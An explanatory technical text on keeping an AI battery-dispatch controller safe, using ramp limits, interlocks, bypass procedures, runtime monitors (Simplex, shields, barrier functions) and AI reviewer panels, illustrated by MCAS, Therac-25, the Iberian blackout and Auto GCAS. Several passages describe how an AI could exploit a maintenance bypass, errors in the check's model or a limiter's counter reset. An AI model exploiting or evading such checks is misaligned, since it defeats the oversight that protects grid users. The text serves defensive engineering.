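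### Two hundred batteries within their limits

A limit that is safe for one machine may not be safe for many. Suppose a supplier limits each of 200 batteries to a change of 5 MW a minute, so that each takes two minutes to reverse. This is harmless on one battery, but if all 200 move together, the fleet changes by 1,000 MW a minute, even though every battery would report that it had stayed within its limit. If nothing responded, the grid would reach 49 Hz in 24 seconds.

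Engineers can keep the fleet to 100 MW a minute by giving each battery a fixed share of 0.5 MW a minute, which works even if the batteries can't communicate. However, a battery can't change its power faster when the others are idle. A central limiter could reassign unused shares to the batteries that need them, but the fleet's safety would then depend on a network and one more computer. The fixed share probably costs little income, because the AI updates its settings every five minutes and a battery can change by 2.5 MW in that time.

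Someone has to recalculate each battery's share as the fleet grows. With 300 batteries, a share of 0.5 MW a minute would allow 150 MW a minute across the fleet, so the share would have to fall to 0.33 MW a minute. An engineer who copies the old settings to the hundred new batteries will break the fleet's limit.

The same thing can happen across companies. Ten fleets with different owners could each obey a limit of 100 MW a minute and together change by 1,000 MW a minute, most likely when they all react to the same price. No single owner can prevent this. The grid operator has to limit their combined change or hold enough reserve to cover the worst case.

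### MCAS and permitted steps that add up

A limit on each step can fail if the system repeats the step, just as a limit on each machine can fail if many machines act together. The best-known case of repeated steps is MCAS, conventional flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

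Boeing first planned to let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised this to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. The stabiliser could tilt a little under 5 degrees in the direction MCAS moved it, so one activation could use about half of the range. The limit applied to each activation separately, and Boeing set no limit on the total. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could activate again five seconds later and move the stabiliser by up to another 2.5 degrees.

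On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, a faulty sensor kept triggering MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain cancelled most of these movements, but later corrections were too small, so the tilt built up until the crew lost control. All 189 people on board died. A second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 157.

Boeing's redesign compares readings from two sensors and allows only one activation each time the nose is too high. It also limits the movement so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. This limit seems the most useful change for other industries, because it applies to the overall result rather than to each step.

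A limit of 100 MW per command would have the same fault as the original MCAS, because an AI that sent a new command every ten seconds could still complete the 2,000 MW swing in about three minutes. Limiting the change per minute is better, but if the limiter's counter resets at the start of each clock minute, the AI could move the fleet by 100 MW just before the reset and another 100 MW just after it. A limiter that controls the rate continuously prevents this.

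Even a well-chosen ramp limit lets the fleet reach any output within 20 minutes, so the AI also needs a limit on how far it can move the fleet's output. Since a person approves the day's plan, a simple choice would be to keep the AI within, say, 300 MW of that plan. The limiter should measure this from the plan, not from the fleet's latest output. Otherwise each correction by an operator would let the AI move the output by another 300 MW, much as the pilots' corrections let MCAS move the stabilizer again.

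### When a tight limit does harm

A strict ramp limit could prevent the batteries from helping in an emergency. If a 1,000 MW power station failed, the frequency would initially fall at about 0.21 Hz per second and reach 49 Hz in 4.8 seconds. An idle battery fleet could replace most of the lost power within a second or so. Limited to 100 MW a minute, it would add only 8 MW before the frequency reached 49 Hz.

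New York gave its drivers a button that lifts the speed limit for 15 seconds, for example to merge safely onto a highway. In the city's first 50-vehicle trial, drivers pressed it about 600 times in almost 215,000 kilometres, according to Cities Today, or roughly once every 360 kilometres. That seems a modest rate, though the total doesn't show how many uses were real emergencies.

An AI should not be able to override its own ramp limit, because a mistaken AI would do so for the wrong reasons. The limit should apply only to the AI's commands, so each battery's own frequency response can still act at full speed, but only in the direction that brings the frequency back towards 50 Hz. The AI could neither trigger nor block this response.

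The 40 batteries on the shared line need another exception. If the line overloads, they should be able to stop discharging immediately. The grid would lose at most 200 MW, and its frequency would initially fall by only about 0.04 Hz per second. Extending the exception to all 200 batteries would be dangerous, since it would allow the sudden loss of 1,000 MW that the limit is meant to prevent.

### Where to enforce the limit

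Engineers can put a limit in the AI's own software, in the firmware of each device (the built-in program that runs it) or in the hardware. A limit in the AI's software offers little protection because it is not separate from the AI, but it helps the AI make plans that the equipment can carry out. Without it, the AI might plan to sell power that the batteries won't deliver.

Firmware is the natural place for the ramp limit because it is close to the equipment, acts within milliseconds, is simple enough to test thoroughly and doesn't depend on the AI or the network. But all 200 batteries probably run the same version, so a faulty update could remove the limit from every battery on the same night. The utility should therefore install updates on a few batteries first, and it has to control who can change the settings.

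Hardware limits are the hardest to alter. If a battery's electronics can physically deliver only 5 MW, no software command can make it deliver more. But hardware limits are coarse, because many 5 MW batteries acting together can still produce the 2,000 MW swing, and operators cannot adjust the rating from season to season.

A separate device can combine some of these advantages. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from the International Society of Automation, describes how engineers dealt with industrial controllers whose software was too complex to verify completely. For some very high-risk systems, they surrounded the controller with a simple logic device that they could test fully. The controller kept its modern features but could operate only within the device's limits. The 40 batteries on the shared line could have such a device, with its own current meter, in their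 substation.

Wherever the limit is placed, the AI must not choose its value. In a hypothetical case from the same briefing, an operator sets the maximum load for an electric-vehicle charging station on the advice of an AI assistant, which relies on a machine-learning forecast. The forecast is wrong, the chargers draw more power than the local line can supply, and the line disconnects. Although a person had approved the limit, it failed because its value came from the same forecast whose errors it was meant to guard against.

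## Interlocks that block dangerous combinations of actions

A limiter makes a command safer by making it smaller or slower, but some commands have no smaller version. For example, a switch that connects a power line to the ground is either open or closed. Closing it is a routine step before repairs if the line is dead, but causes a short circuit if the line is live. Commands like this need an interlock, which here would block the switch from closing while the line is live.

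Factory machines have the simplest interlocks. The guard around a saw may have a gate with a switch that lets the motor run only while the gate is shut. A heavy blade keeps turning after the power goes off, so better guards also keep the gate locked until the blade stops.

A trapped key does a similar job without electronics. One key fits both the power switch and the gate. It comes out of the power switch only when the power is off, and removing it locks the switch off. A worker then opens the gate with it, and the gate's lock holds the key until the gate is shut. Nobody can restore the power while the gate is open, because the only key is in the gate. The protection fails if somebody cuts a spare key.

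### How a railway sets a route

Points are the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another. When a signaller or a computer requests a route through a junction, the interlocking (the signalling logic) works through a fixed sequence:

1. It checks that no conflicting route is in use and that the track ahead is empty.
2. It moves the points and waits until detectors confirm that they are locked in position.
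3. It locks the route, so that no command can move those points or set a conflicting route.
4. It lets the signal change from red.
5. It releases the points after the train has passed over them.

When a route is cancelled, the signal can return to red at once, but a train close to it may be unable to stop. The interlocking therefore keeps the points locked for a set time, often a couple of minutes, in case the train runs past the signal.

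If an AI that decides the order of trains requests two crossing routes, the interlocking grants only one, and the other train waits. The AI can cause long delays, but it can't set up a collision this way as long as the interlocking works. The onboard speed protection, not the interlocking, has the job of stopping a train that passes a red signal.

### Switching a power line

Crews use three kinds of device to take a power line out of service. A circuit breaker interrupts the current. An isolating switch then makes a second gap in the circuit, so the line stays disconnected even if the breaker closes by mistake. The isolating switch can't interrupt a heavy current. If it opened under load, the current would continue through the air as an arc, which could destroy the switch and injure anyone nearby. Finally, an earthing switch connects the dead line to the ground to protect the crew.

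*Advancement of Safety Features for Industrial Power System Operations and Control* (Pandya, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) lists the conditions for each device at a large oil and gas site. This table simplifies them for one end of a line that connects to its substation through two breakers.

| Command | Breakers | Isolating switch | Earthing switch | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a breaker | Any position | Any position | Any position | None |
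| Open or close the isolating switch | Both open | – | Open | Far end of the line not earthed |
| Close the earthing switch | Any position | Open | – | Far end disconnected and the line dead |
| Close a breaker | – | Fully open or fully closed | Any position | No active trip, and healthy voltages |

The last row doesn't need to check the earthing switch. The second and third rows already prevent the isolating and earthing switches from being closed together, so a closed breaker can't feed current into the earth connection.

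Suppose a utility has unwisely let a language-model agent operate the switches on the line that 40 of the batteries share. The line is carrying 180 MW. The agent has to prepare the line for repair, but an old note leads it to assume the breakers are already open.

1. The agent orders the isolating switch to open. The breakers are closed, so the interlock blocks the command and prevents an arc.
2. It orders the earthing switch to close. The isolating switch is still closed, so the interlock blocks this too.
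3. It opens both breakers. The table has no condition for this, so they open, and the 180 MW moves to neighbouring lines.
4. It opens the isolating switch, which the table now allows.
5. It tries the earthing switch again. The line is still live from its far end, so the interlock blocks the command until someone disconnects that end.

The interlock blocked three dangerous commands, and would have blocked them however often the agent tried. But it allowed the third step, which could overload the neighbouring lines and start a blackout, because the devices were in a permitted combination and the table doesn't include the load on other lines.

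### Permission and action

An interlock prevents an action, while a trip carries one out whether or not anyone has given a command. If a power line is already overloaded, a trip disconnects it, but an interlock does nothing to relieve it. In Lundteigen's example of a pressurised tank, an alarm sounds at a "high" pressure, and a trip closes a valve at a "high high" one. An interlock might stop an operator from reopening the inlet until the pressure had fallen.

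The two should also behave differently when information is missing. An interlock should normally block the action. At the oil and gas site, a breaker can't close unless sensors confirm that the switches around it are fully open or fully closed, because a half-open switch could arc.

Blocking every action would be dangerous because operators stop a fault by opening a breaker. Pandya and colleagues describe a switching procedure that forbids closing the breaker while the main protective relay is out of service, but an operator can still open it from a local panel.

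The site has two protective relays for each high-voltage circuit, but only the main one checks remote commands to open and close the devices, because engineers consider those commands less critical than trips. Relying on one set of checks seems reasonable when people operate a switch occasionally. It is worth reconsidering for an AI that might send hundreds of switching commands, since a fault in the checks could affect more commands.

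### Mechanical, wired and software interlocks

Engineers can build the same condition into metal, wiring or software.

| Version | Cost | Flexibility | What an AI or intruder could change remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, such as a bar that blocks a switch | Low on one machine, impractical over long distances | Needs new parts, and takes no account of voltage or the far end | Nothing |
| Hard-wired, with position contacts in the switch's control circuit | Cable and labour for every condition | Needs rewiring | Nothing in the logic itself |
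| Logic in a protective relay | Low for each extra condition | Easy to change, and can include signals from the far end | The logic, with an engineer's login, and possibly the far-end signals |
| Logic in the control-room software | Lowest | Easiest to change | The logic, or the route a command takes, if another route avoids the check |

Pandya and colleagues favour moving much of the logic into relays linked by optical fibre, which reduces cabling, points of failure and maintenance. Two of the four authors work for a relay manufacturer, but their argument for relays is sound on one point, that a bar between two switches can't detect whether the far end of a line is live.

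The proposed design backs up the software with hardware. For the most critical devices, a relay output is wired in series with the coil that operates the switch, in addition to the manufacturer's own interlocks. An AI that got past the control-room check would still have to get past the relay and then the mechanical interlocks. The control-room check remains useful because it can report early which condition the AI's command fails, but it shouldn't be the only barrier, especially since intruders have reprogrammed safety controllers before.

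### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated some patients with an electron beam and others with X-rays. To make X-rays, it made the beam about a hundred times stronger and fired it at a metal target. The strong beam was safe only with the target and a filter in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks to ensure that both were there. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

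Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died from them. If an operator chose X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, one fault could leave the machine with a mixture of the two settings.

The software check that was supposed to replace the interlock also had a fault. The program added one to a counter each time it ran a set-up test, and it checked the position of the target only if the counter was not zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator who pressed the "set" button at that moment could start the beam with the target out of place.

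The Therac-20 also had the first fault, but there it only blew fuses, because the hardware stopped the beam. Years of safe treatment were therefore evidence that the interlocks worked, but showed little about whether the software was safe. A utility would make the same mistake if it removed hardware interlocks because its AI had run behind them for years without an accident.

### Trips that spread: the Iberian blackout

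A trip can protect one piece of equipment and still harm the grid. On 28 April 2025, a chain of trips helped black out mainland Spain and Portugal, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarizes it in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), as does Power Magazine in *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

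The failure began with high voltage, not low frequency. In an alternating-current grid, some power flows back and forth without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power and measure it in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. When that equipment disconnects, the voltage rises, which may cause nearby equipment to disconnect too.

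| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces trip, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
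| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports that the Granada transformer was absorbing 165 MVAr when it tripped. The voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, within the usual European range of 380 to 420 kV. But the trade magazine Modern Power Systems reports that the overvoltage protection acted on the 220 kV side. A transformer can adjust the voltage ratio between its two sides, but each step typically comes after a delay of 30 to 120 seconds. A fast rise on one side therefore reaches the other, where the voltage may already be close to the trip setting.

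The panel attributed part of the blackout to protection settings. It found that many settings did not follow the rules or suit the grid's needs. Some plants had overvoltage thresholds below the required level, and some tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) adds that some relays measured the voltage away from the point where the plant connected to the grid.

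But the panel did not name these settings, or anything else, as the single cause. Conventional power stations contributed too little to voltage control. Many renewable plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. Operators had to manually switch on shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, and only about 58% of that capacity was connected at 12:32. Emergency disconnection of customers worked as designed, but that design was mainly for low frequency.

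Even with correct settings, a plant could trip just above the permitted operating voltage. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, but required some generators to stay connected only up to 435 kV and others up to 440 kV.

The panel also did not assign legal responsibility. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, denies any breach that could have caused the blackout. In December 2026 the Spanish regulator was preparing its first fines, for minor infringements, which carry fines of up to €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports three very serious cases, including cases against Red Eléctrica's parent company and the utility Iberdrola.

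Albustami and Taha simulated the mechanism on standard test networks. In the worst event on each of three networks, 11, 4 and 17 other plants tripped within a second. With the overvoltage relays switched off, only 3, 1 and 1 plants reached the voltage at which they would have tripped. Plants still need the relays, which protect equipment from damage. With the relays on, trips fell to 2, 0 and 1 when the plants controlled voltage instead of keeping a fixed ratio. A 0.2-second delay cut trips from 17 to 6 on the third network but hardly helped on the others. Albustami and Taha did not compare these results with measurements from a real grid.

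The battery fleet could cause a similar voltage rise without any trip. If the batteries were discharging at 1,000 MW and absorbing reactive power at a fixed power factor of 0.98, they would absorb about 203 MVAr (0.203 MVAr per megawatt). If the AI then cut their output to zero, the grid would lose all of that absorption, which is more than it lost at Granada. The effect would be weaker if the batteries were far apart, and a ramp limit would spread it over ten minutes. Setting the batteries to control voltage would address the cause more directly.

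Before the AI takes control, engineers should also check that each battery's overvoltage threshold, delay and measuring point suit the grid's needs. The panel recommends such checks for generators, and recommends investigating any unexpected trip in normal operation. A battery that disconnects unexpectedly may reveal a wrong setting that the other 199 share.

### Bypassing a protection safely

A maintenance bypass can stay in place after the job ends, and some bypasses are accidental. In 1988, a technician rewiring signals near Clapham Junction in London left an old wire connected at one end. The loose end later touched a terminal and fed current to a relay, so a signal failed to turn red behind a stationary train. Another train hit the stationary one, and 35 people died. Nobody had done the independent wire count that would have found the mistake.

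For the relay on the batteries' shared line, a bypass procedure could work like this:

1. **Request.** The crew names the relay, the hazard it covers and the reason for the bypass.
2. **Approval.** An engineer responsible for protection approves it. This can't be the person who asked, a trader who earns money from the batteries, or an AI.
3. **Time limit.** The approval lasts for the job, say four hours, and never beyond the shift without a new decision. An alarm sounds at the end. The relay shouldn't switch itself back on, because it could trip the line during a test.
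4. **Compensation.** A second relay has to cover short circuits, or the line comes out of service. An operator reduces the 40 batteries to zero and watches a separate meter.
5. **Restoration.** The crew removes the bypass and tests that the relay really trips. Someone else checks the wiring and settings before the AI regains control of the 40 batteries.

The AI should lose control of those batteries at least ten minutes before the bypass starts, so they have time to ramp down to zero. Pandya and colleagues describe substation devices that have a switch with "local" and "remote" positions. In the local position, commands from the control system have no effect. A similar switch on the batteries would block the AI's commands even if the AI kept sending them.

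One reason to stop the AI while an interlock is bypassed for maintenance is that an optimising controller can learn to exploit the bypass. Maintenance can also mislead the AI. Technicians often test a relay by feeding it an artificial current. If the AI reads the same signal, it may respond to an overload that doesn't exist, or ignore a real one.

If the grid badly needs the 40 batteries that day, an operator can set them to a fixed output that leaves plenty of spare capacity on the line. Railways make a similar compromise when a fault holds a signal at red. The signaller may authorise a driver to pass it, but the driver must go slowly enough to stop short of any obstruction.

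### Combinations that nobody listed

An interlock blocks only the combinations that someone has listed. The list can be complete for a small substation, because seven devices with two positions each have 128 combinations and an engineer can check them all. Railway designers similarly draw up tables of every route and the routes that conflict with it. Battery dispatch has far too many combinations for this, so it relies more on limits.

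Even a complete list of switch positions leaves out other conditions, such as how heavily each line is loaded. The agent in the example could therefore open two breakers and overload the neighbouring lines. Engineers could add a condition that those lines must have spare capacity, but it would have to apply only to the AI's planned switching. Otherwise it could prevent an operator from disconnecting a line that was on fire.

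Albustami and Taha's method goes further by calculating whether an event would push any overvoltage relay past its setting. It still examines only the events in its library, and it needs good data. When the simulated operators had voltage measurements only from the transmission side, there was too little information for a safe verdict on 98% of plants. In a larger simulation resembling Spain before the blackout, the method correctly flagged the fall in renewable output that started the collapse, but it also flagged 45 of the other 73 events in the library. Those warnings may have been justified because the grid was already so close to failure, but an interlock that blocked every flagged action would leave operators with few options, and they would probably bypass it.

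## Checking each AI command before it takes effect

A command check is software outside the AI that accepts, changes or rejects every proposed command before it reaches the equipment. It works out what each command would do, whereas an interlock compares the command with a list of forbidden combinations, which nobody can write for 200 batteries. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that any generative model used in operations needs something like a command check, because "prompts are not enforceable constraints" and the model's outputs are only proposals. The paper offers no experiment, but the main designs for command checks are older than language models, and engineers have already used them on aircraft, cars and robots.

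### Safe now and safe later

A check that tests only whether the next state breaks a limit will approve commands that make a later breach unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but which no brakes could stop in time. The paper therefore defines a safe set of only those states from which the equipment can stay within its limits indefinitely, given what its brakes or motors can do.

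The battery fleet has the same problem with its energy reserve for the evening peak. Rearranging the formula for the fleet's highest safe output, P = √(2rE), gives a safety margin:

h = E − P²/(2r)

As before, E is the stored energy above the reserve, P the output and r the ramp limit of 100 MW a minute. The last term is the energy the fleet uses while ramping down to zero. The fleet is in the safe set while h is zero or more. Suppose it is discharging at 1,000 MW with only 20 MWh left above the reserve. Ramping down would use 83 MWh. A check that looked only one minute ahead would predict 3 MWh still left and approve another minute at full output. The fleet would then have to take 80 MWh from the reserve while ramping down.

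### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture pairs the AI with a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor decides which of them commands the equipment. Engineers first proposed it as a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). In the basic version that Hobbs and colleagues set out, the monitor repeats four steps:

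1. Read the current state and the AI's proposed command.
2. Predict the next state if the command takes effect.
3. If that state is in the safe set, send the command.
4. If it isn't, send the backup controller's command instead.

To protect the energy reserve, the backup could ramp the fleet down at 100 MW a minute. Suppose the fleet is delivering 600 MW with 50 MWh left above the reserve, and the AI commands an increase of 100 MW over the next minute. That would leave 39.2 MWh above the reserve, but ramping down from 700 MW would use 40.8 MWh. The monitor therefore rejects the command, and the backup reduces the output to 500 MW instead.

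A short proof shows that this works. The backup can keep the equipment inside the safe set from any state in that set, and the AI's commands get through only if they lead to a state in the set. The equipment therefore never leaves the safe set, whatever the AI commands. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so it still holds after the model is updated, as a relay's test results do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on Simplex because complete verification of realistic learned controllers is not yet feasible.

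*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching rule the key challenge of the design. The rule must also specify when the AI gets control back. In the example, the AI could request 600 MW again after a minute, and the monitor would allow it because the margin would still be just above zero. A minute later, the monitor would have to switch to the backup again. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "latched" version that avoids this by leaving the backup in control until the equipment meets a separate release condition.

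*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in the traditional design, the backup controller kept control permanently once it took over. The paper's version returns control to the AI and can also retrain it during operation so that it proposes fewer unsafe commands. Retraining is harder to justify on a grid, because a retrained AI dispatcher may place different demands on the relays that back it up.

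### Shields: simulating each command

One formula describes the safe set for the energy reserve, but there is rarely such a formula for the loading and voltage of a whole network. A shield simulates the result of each command instead:

1. Simulate the grid for one step with the AI's command in effect.
2. From there, simulate the backup controller taking over, until the grid reaches a state in which it can safely stay.
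3. If the simulation breaks no limit at any point, send the AI's command.
4. Otherwise, replace it with a safer one.

Some shields skip the second step, which makes them faster, but they can then approve a command that leaves the system no safe way to recover. Simulating further ahead takes more computing time, and longer forecasts are less accurate.

A shield can also work with a backup that hasn't been proven safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) addresses the problem that a provably safe backup can be difficult to build. Hobbs and colleagues explain that in such a system, the backup can propose a complete recovery plan, which the monitor tests. If the backup later fails to find a new plan that passes, the equipment follows the last one that did. Even a neural network could propose the plans, because the equipment follows only those that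 have passed the monitor's test.

### Barrier functions: changing a command as little as possible

Simplex either accepts the AI's command or discards it. A control barrier function allows something in between. It is a function h(x) of the equipment's state x that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The margin h above is an example, with E and P as the state. In its simplest form, the check permits only commands that satisfy:

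dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that engineers choose. The margin may fall quickly while it is large, but must fall more slowly as it shrinks and can't fall at all once it reaches zero. The check picks the permitted command closest to the one the AI asked for.

Suppose α is 0.5 per minute and the fleet is again delivering 600 MW with 50 MWh above the reserve. Ramping down would use 30 MWh, so the margin is 20 MWh and may fall by at most 10 MWh a minute. A steady output of 600 MW already uses energy at that rate, so the AI may hold the output but not raise it.

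More generally, if the output changes at rate u, the margin falls at rate P(1 + u/r). The highest permitted rate of change is therefore u = r(αh/P − 1), capped at the ramp limit. The table compares the two designs when the fleet is at 600 MW and the AI commands an increase of 100 MW a minute.

| Energy above the reserve | Margin h | Simplex | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 MWh | 40 MWh | +100 MW a minute | +100 MW a minute |
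| 60 MWh | 30 MWh | +100 MW a minute | +50 MW a minute |
| 50 MWh | 20 MWh | −100 MW a minute | No change |
| 40 MWh | 10 MWh | −100 MW a minute | −50 MW a minute |
| 30 MWh | 0 | −100 MW a minute | −100 MW a minute |

The barrier function corrects the AI's commands earlier but more gently. A larger α would let the AI get closer to the safety limit before a sharper correction.

Barrier functions of this kind suit battery output, which can take any value between two limits. A shield makes more sense for switching commands, which are either on or off. A utility could use both, and keep a Simplex backup for times when neither finds an acceptable command.

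### A shield on a simulated grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a shield in Grid2Op, a simulator for research on automated grid control. A neural network learned by trial and error to run a small test grid. Malik then forced one line out of service and measured how many of 200 time steps each controller survived. A line loading of 1 means the line is at its limit. The results are averages over 20 runs.

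| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Commands vetoed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

In the hierarchical version, the learned part proposes broad changes to the network and a separate layer checks whether they are feasible.

The first two rows are the best evidence for the shield, since adding it roughly tripled survival. But the average peak was still 14% over the limit, although the shield was supposed to veto any command it predicted would push a line above 0.98. This is probably because the shield looked only one step ahead and replaced each vetoed command with doing nothing. If the outage has already overloaded a line, doing nothing leaves it overloaded. A one-step check doesn't guarantee hard limits, although Malik describes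 the shield as enforcing them.

The shield also vetoed about one command in seven. That rate puts it in high-demand mode, so a fault in the shield itself would soon have consequences. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such checks are meant to add confidence, and that the controller itself must still be trusted to some degree.

The hierarchical controller did best, but its shield intervened only once in every four runs, so most of the improvement must have come from the policy. It is hard to tell how skilful that policy was. According to the paper's appendix, the controllers could only disconnect a single line or do nothing. A policy that nearly always did nothing would also rarely trigger the shield, and Malik's results don't compare the controllers with one that always does nothing.

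Malik also tried the controllers on a larger grid with 59 lines, without retraining them. All survived the full 200 steps, including the plain policy, which had a peak loading of 0.88, so the test was too easy to show whether a shield improves survival. The shield-only version had a slightly worse peak loading of 0.91, but the paper describes that version as a learned policy in one place and as random actions in another.

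The experiment also made the shield's task easier by using the simulator's own model to predict what the simulator would do, whereas a real grid would differ from the model. Malik accepts that real use would need fast, reliable approximations, and suggests looking several steps ahead.

### Auto GCAS: a check in service

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has protected F-16 fighter pilots since 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover now, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. Auto GCAS is a form of Simplex in which the human pilot is the untrusted controller.

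In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. With the pilot unconscious in a steep dive, the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed otherwise. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, and both come from organisations that developed the system. Such crashes were common before Auto GCAS. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the US Air Force had 34 of them in F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

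The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to make Auto GCAS wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a successful recovery. Grid operators would similarly resist a check that often rejected harmless commands.

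An F-16 pilot can override or switch off Auto GCAS, the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system. That makes sense for a trained person who may have seen something the system hasn't detected, but an AI controller should not be able to override or switch off the system that checks its commands.

### What a guarantee depends on

The proofs behind these designs are sound, but each one assumes things about the equipment that may not be true.

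One assumption is that the check's model of the fleet is correct. If a fifth of the batteries failed to respond to a ramp-down command, the fleet could reduce its output by only 80 MW a minute. Ramping down from 1,000 MW to zero would then use 104 MWh instead of 83, and a check designed for the full rate would let the fleet take 21 MWh from the reserve. Engineers can add a buffer by designing the check for the slower rate. They can also simulate a range of possible outcomes and allow a command only if all of them are safe. A buffer matters more with a profit-seeking AI, which could learn to exploit an error in the model.

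The sensors also have to be reliable. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes an F-16 with Auto GCAS that crashed in South Korea in May 2023 after a partial power loss 11 seconds into the flight. While the pilot was flying in cloud, the fault caused the horizon display to give a false reading without any warning. It also cut off the navigation data that Auto GCAS needed, so the system didn't operate. The pilot ejected with minor injuries.

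One fault had therefore both misled the controller and disabled its protection. Auto GCAS was right not to act on bad data, because doing so might have rolled the aircraft upside down and pulled it into the ground. But the shared fault shows why a battery check needs its own meters. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend testing whether each component is still sending signals and whether its readings are plausible. These tests would catch a dead meter, but probably not one that reads 5% low.

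A safe action must also always be available. An aircraft can nearly always climb, but a grid has no single action that is safe in every emergency. After the forced outage in Malik's experiment, disconnecting another line and doing nothing may both have been unsafe. Grid operators usually avoid this by running the network so that it can survive the loss of any one line. A shield can apply the same rule by simulating each command followed by each possible outage, and rejecting the command if any outage would cause an overload that the backup couldn't relieve.

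Checking commands by simulation takes computing time. If a grid has 1,000 lines and the check runs one 20-millisecond simulation per line, checking one command takes 20 seconds. This is fast enough for an AI that updates battery settings every five minutes, but far too slow for a response to falling frequency. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saves time by considering only one recovery manoeuvre.

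Engineers have to decide what happens if the check doesn't finish in time. Letting the command through anyway would defeat the purpose of the check, and holding output at its present level could drain the reserve. The safest default is usually to follow the last recovery plan that passed the check. Approvals should also expire quickly, because a power line may trip after the check but before the command takes effect.

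### When another AI does the checking

A simulation won't show that a switching request is based on a three-year-old maintenance note or contradicts what the crew asked for. A second language model might detect such problems, so some developers now use AI models to check other AI models' commands.

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, tested this on 500 invented changes to cloud computing systems, such as deleting a backup or opening a firewall. Panels of two to seven AI reviewers, drawn from different model families and given roles such as security auditor, voted on each change. These are the results on the cases held back for testing:

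| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The AI reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The copies did no better than an AI reviewing its own work, as one would expect if they make the same mistakes. But some of the mixed panel's improvement may have come from better reviewers rather than diversity, because it could also draw on two frontier models, while the panel of copies used only compact, fast models. The roles also mattered, since replacing them with generic ones raised unsafe approvals to 14.8%.

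He and Yu then estimated what would happen if the reviewers' errors coincided more often. With fully correlated errors, the mixed panel would approve 8.4% of unsafe changes, 28 times the 0.3% in the main test. An unsafe approval is a failure on demand, so the main test's rate would mean a probability of failure on demand of 0.003, which is in the SIL 2 range, while 8.4% would barely reach SIL 1. No utility could claim either level from this experiment, because the cases came from templates, He and Yu labelled them themselves, and none involved physical equipment. The correlation between reviewers on a real grid is also unknown, and the earlier evidence that capable models share many errors suggests that it isn't close to zero.

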